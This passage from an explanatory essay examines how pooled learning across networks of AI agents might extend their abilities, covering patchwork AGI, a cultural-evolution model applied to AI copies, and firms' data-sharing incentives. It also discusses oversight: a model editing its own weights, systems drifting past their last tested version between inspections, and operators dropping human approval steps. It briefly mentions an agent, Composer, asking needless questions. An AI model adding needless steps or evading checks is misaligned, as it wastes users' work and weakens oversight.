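He also predicted that robotics would start working much faster than people expected. The fleet of 96 robots that reached a 97.3 per cent success rate gives that forecast some support, at least for tasks the researchers chose.

### General ability from a network of limited agents

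Both sides of that dispute have a single model in mind. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will instead first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI.

Their argument starts from differences between agents. One may be good at searching company filings, another at extracting figures and a third at running code. If agents can find one another and delegate, a network of them can produce a financial analysis that no single agent could. This is also cheaper than using the most powerful model for every small step. As agents with new skills join, the network can take on more kinds of work, until it covers most of what people do.

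It is doubtful whether a network that has every skill a job needs can combine them well enough to do the job. Kim and colleagues' teams did badly on step-by-step planning, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's five agents did worse than guessing even though they held all the evidence between them. The July message board shows that agents can sometimes organize a division of labour for themselves, but nearly all of those agents ran the same model on closely related tasks. An open network would combine agents from many companies, and their owners may want different things.

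Patchwork ability also doesn't require pooled learning. To become steadily more capable, though, the network would have to accumulate what its members learn, as human societies do.

### The comparison with human culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a model of this accumulation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few happen to do better, and the next generation copies the best of them. With *N* people, the average skill changes in each generation by

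−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* is how far a typical copy falls short and *β* is how much the copies vary. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who improves on the original. With *α* = 5 and *β* = 1, a group of about 83 people just maintains its skill. A smaller group loses skill, while a thousand people gain 2.5 units per generation and ten thousand gain 4.8.

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost bone tools and other complex technology after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Archaeologists dispute that history and how closely tool complexity is related to population size elsewhere. The model's reasoning still makes it easy to see what changes when the learners are copies of one AI system.

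Copies can reproduce a note or a set of weights exactly, so *α* falls to zero and no minimum population is needed to keep a skill. But identical copies vary less, and in Henrich's model all improvement comes from variation. With *α* = 0 and *β* = 0.1, a million copies gain 1.4 units per generation, which is less than a population of ten thousand people gains. However, the copies can go through generations much faster. A human generation takes about 25 years, and a system that updated once a day would go through about 9,000 rounds in that time.

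It is unclear whether the variation would last through thousands of rounds of merging. Sutskever doubted that literal copies of himself would add much to research, because a team needs people who think differently. Patel expects AI systems to become more diverse as they learn from different experiences, but merging the copies every night would remove much of the variation that each day's work created.

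The model also assumes that learners can identify the best person to copy. People do this imperfectly, for example by watching who brings home the most fish. AI copies can do it when they can check the result, such as whether a booking succeeded or a program ran. On Moltbook, however, votes hardly separated good information from bad, so a larger population would not have helped.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested whether more contact is always better. Participants in a computer game developed solutions step by step, and the best solutions combined results from different lines of development. In fully connected groups, everyone soon copied the most successful person, so the group pursued only one line. Groups of the same size with only partial contact kept more lines going, and some found complex solutions that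 no fully connected group reached.

This loss of variety could be worse for copies of one model, which start out alike and can exchange everything at once. A developer could keep several branches of a model or skill library separate for a while and combine them later. Wang and colleagues' ten teams of ten agents beat one team of a hundred, although much of that advantage came from choosing the best of ten results. Separation has no such benefit when the task is only to spread a fix that already works, such as the postcode fix, because copies that hadn't yet received it would keep failing.

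### Companies that keep their experience apart

Pathways AI argues that companies will keep their copies of an AI system separate because they will want what the copies learn to stay inside the company. Much valuable knowledge is specific to the firm that developed it and is held in its procedures, records and financial models. If a developer trained a shared model on that knowledge, the firm's competitors could benefit from it by paying to use the model.

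Some developers already cater to this wish for local learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of Engram describes putting the context of a particular task or job into a model's weights, and says that models are now limited more by their understanding of such contexts than by raw intelligence. Engram sells this kind of training, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

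Large customers also like to use several developers' models, partly because one model can make up for another's weaknesses. They can give the same text store to Claude and ChatGPT, but would have to pay separately for each model to learn in its weights. Pathways AI suggests this may keep text in use for longer. But a text store owned by the customer is no more open to other companies than private weights are.

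The argument depends on companies continuing to refuse to share their data even when sharing it would get them a much better model. Pathways AI claims, without giving figures, that most large companies did not use Anthropic's Fable at its release because Anthropic kept their data for 30 days. If the claim is right, these companies turned down a more capable model because of data storage alone, before anyone asked to train on their sessions.

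Patel expects developers to press customers to allow training on their data. They could subsidize customers who agree and deny their best models to those who don't. Denying access could matter more than the subsidy. Suppose a pooled model is worth $5 million a year to each of 1,000 firms if all of them contribute, and each firm's data provide an equal part of that value. Contributing costs a firm $1 million a year because rivals learn from its data. If every firm can use the model regardless, a firm that withholds its data saves $1 million and loses only $5,000, so all the firms withhold and there is no pool. If only contributors can use the model, a firm that withholds loses $5 million to save $1 million, so all of them contribute.

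That condition works only if no other developer offers a model nearly as good without it. Competition has been close so far, and in December 2025 Patel expected it to stay close, because user data had given the leading companies little advantage over one another. By August 2026 he thought continual learning would make a leader's advantage grow faster, since the best model would attract the most useful work and learn the most from it. He didn't reconcile this with his earlier point about diminishing returns. Both can be true if a leader gains mainly from harder and more varied work and little from more of the same.

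Computing costs also favour separate models for large firms. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 answers at once with the same weights. A large company could generate that many with its own version, while one person with a private version might use a hundred times as much computation per answer. Large organizations would then have their own weights and everybody else would share. Separate companies can also come under common ownership. Pathways AI points to investors who buy many businesses and pool their data, which gets around companies' refusal to share with rivals.

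This position is therefore more about who would share than about what sharing could achieve. As with Cursor's Privacy Mode, a shared model could miss problems that arise mainly at the firms that don't share.

### Three ways to go beyond the original design

These forecasts often don't distinguish between several kinds of improvement. A system may do known tasks more reliably, gain a skill nobody trained it for, or get better at learning.

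To show that pooling makes a system more reliable, a developer can repeat the tests from before release, using new examples of the same tasks. The system should succeed more often than a version that had the same total amount of experience but learned from only one user. This would show a gain from pooling, but only in abilities the developer had already trained and tested.

A new skill is harder to establish, because the model may have had it all along. Suppose an agent fails all 100 tests of contesting a refund before release. An agent that succeeds 3 per cent of the time would fail all 100 about one time in 20. In a million attempts by users, it would succeed about 30,000 times, and a skill library could turn those successes into a reliable procedure. Pooling would then have uncovered and spread an ability the model already had. The combined system would still be more capable than its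 developer's tests had shown, which may be what matters to the developer.

To show that pooling created the skill, researchers would have to show that the original model fails even with as many attempts and as much computation as they can give it. The system with the pool would then have to succeed on new cases and fail again when they removed the pool. They would also have to check that the developer hadn't trained the skill in the meantime. Results from the deepest mazes in Nath and colleagues' experiment come close to meeting this standard, since agents working alone almost never received a reward there, but the researchers had set those mazes as tasks.

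The third kind would require the system to need less experience for each new skill, not just to score higher. If its first ten skills took 100 sessions each and its next ten, equally difficult, took 50 each, it might have learned to learn. The later tasks would have to be unrelated to the earlier ones, because otherwise the system could be reusing what it had stored. Researchers would also have to keep the learning software the same. WikiSkill, for example, learned better with a record of its failures, but people had designed that record.

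The preprint that The Rio Times describes shows how limited the evidence still is. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights without ordinary training. In eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another, and there is no evidence that the edited model was better at making the next edit.

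In a second result from the same article, GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing 0.016 per cent of the model's weights. Such a large gain from such a small change suggests that the edit may have brought out an existing ability to solve many of the problems. If the method works more widely, one capable model could teach another by editing its weights directly, without waiting for thousands of examples.

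All three tests compare a system with what it was at release. Patel points out that the release date loses its meaning if the developer updates the weights every day. He would have regulators inspect developers monthly or quarterly instead of concentrating on checks before release. "Original design" would then have to mean the last tested version, and a system could move beyond it between inspections.

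### More skill without more autonomy

Learning a new skill may do little to lengthen the jobs an agent can finish alone. For example, an agent might do each of 19 steps in a 20-step job correctly 95 per cent of the time, but be unable to do the last. If it learns the missing step to the same standard, it completes the whole job 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), and somebody still has to check the result. If all 20 steps become 99 per cent reliable, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Better performance on known tasks, which stays within the original design, can therefore add more autonomy than a new ability.

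How much an agent does without help also depends on its training rewards, as Composer's needless questions showed, and on whether the operator requires a person to approve its actions.

Pooling could also loosen such rules by showing people how reliable an agent is. A single user who sees 20 sessions without a mistake can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 14 per cent. An operator who sees 10,000 such sessions across many users can be equally confident that it is below 0.03 per cent. The operator might then drop the approval step even though the agent had learned nothing new. That would be a mistake if the sessions were all alike, or if the agent had made errors that nobody noticed.
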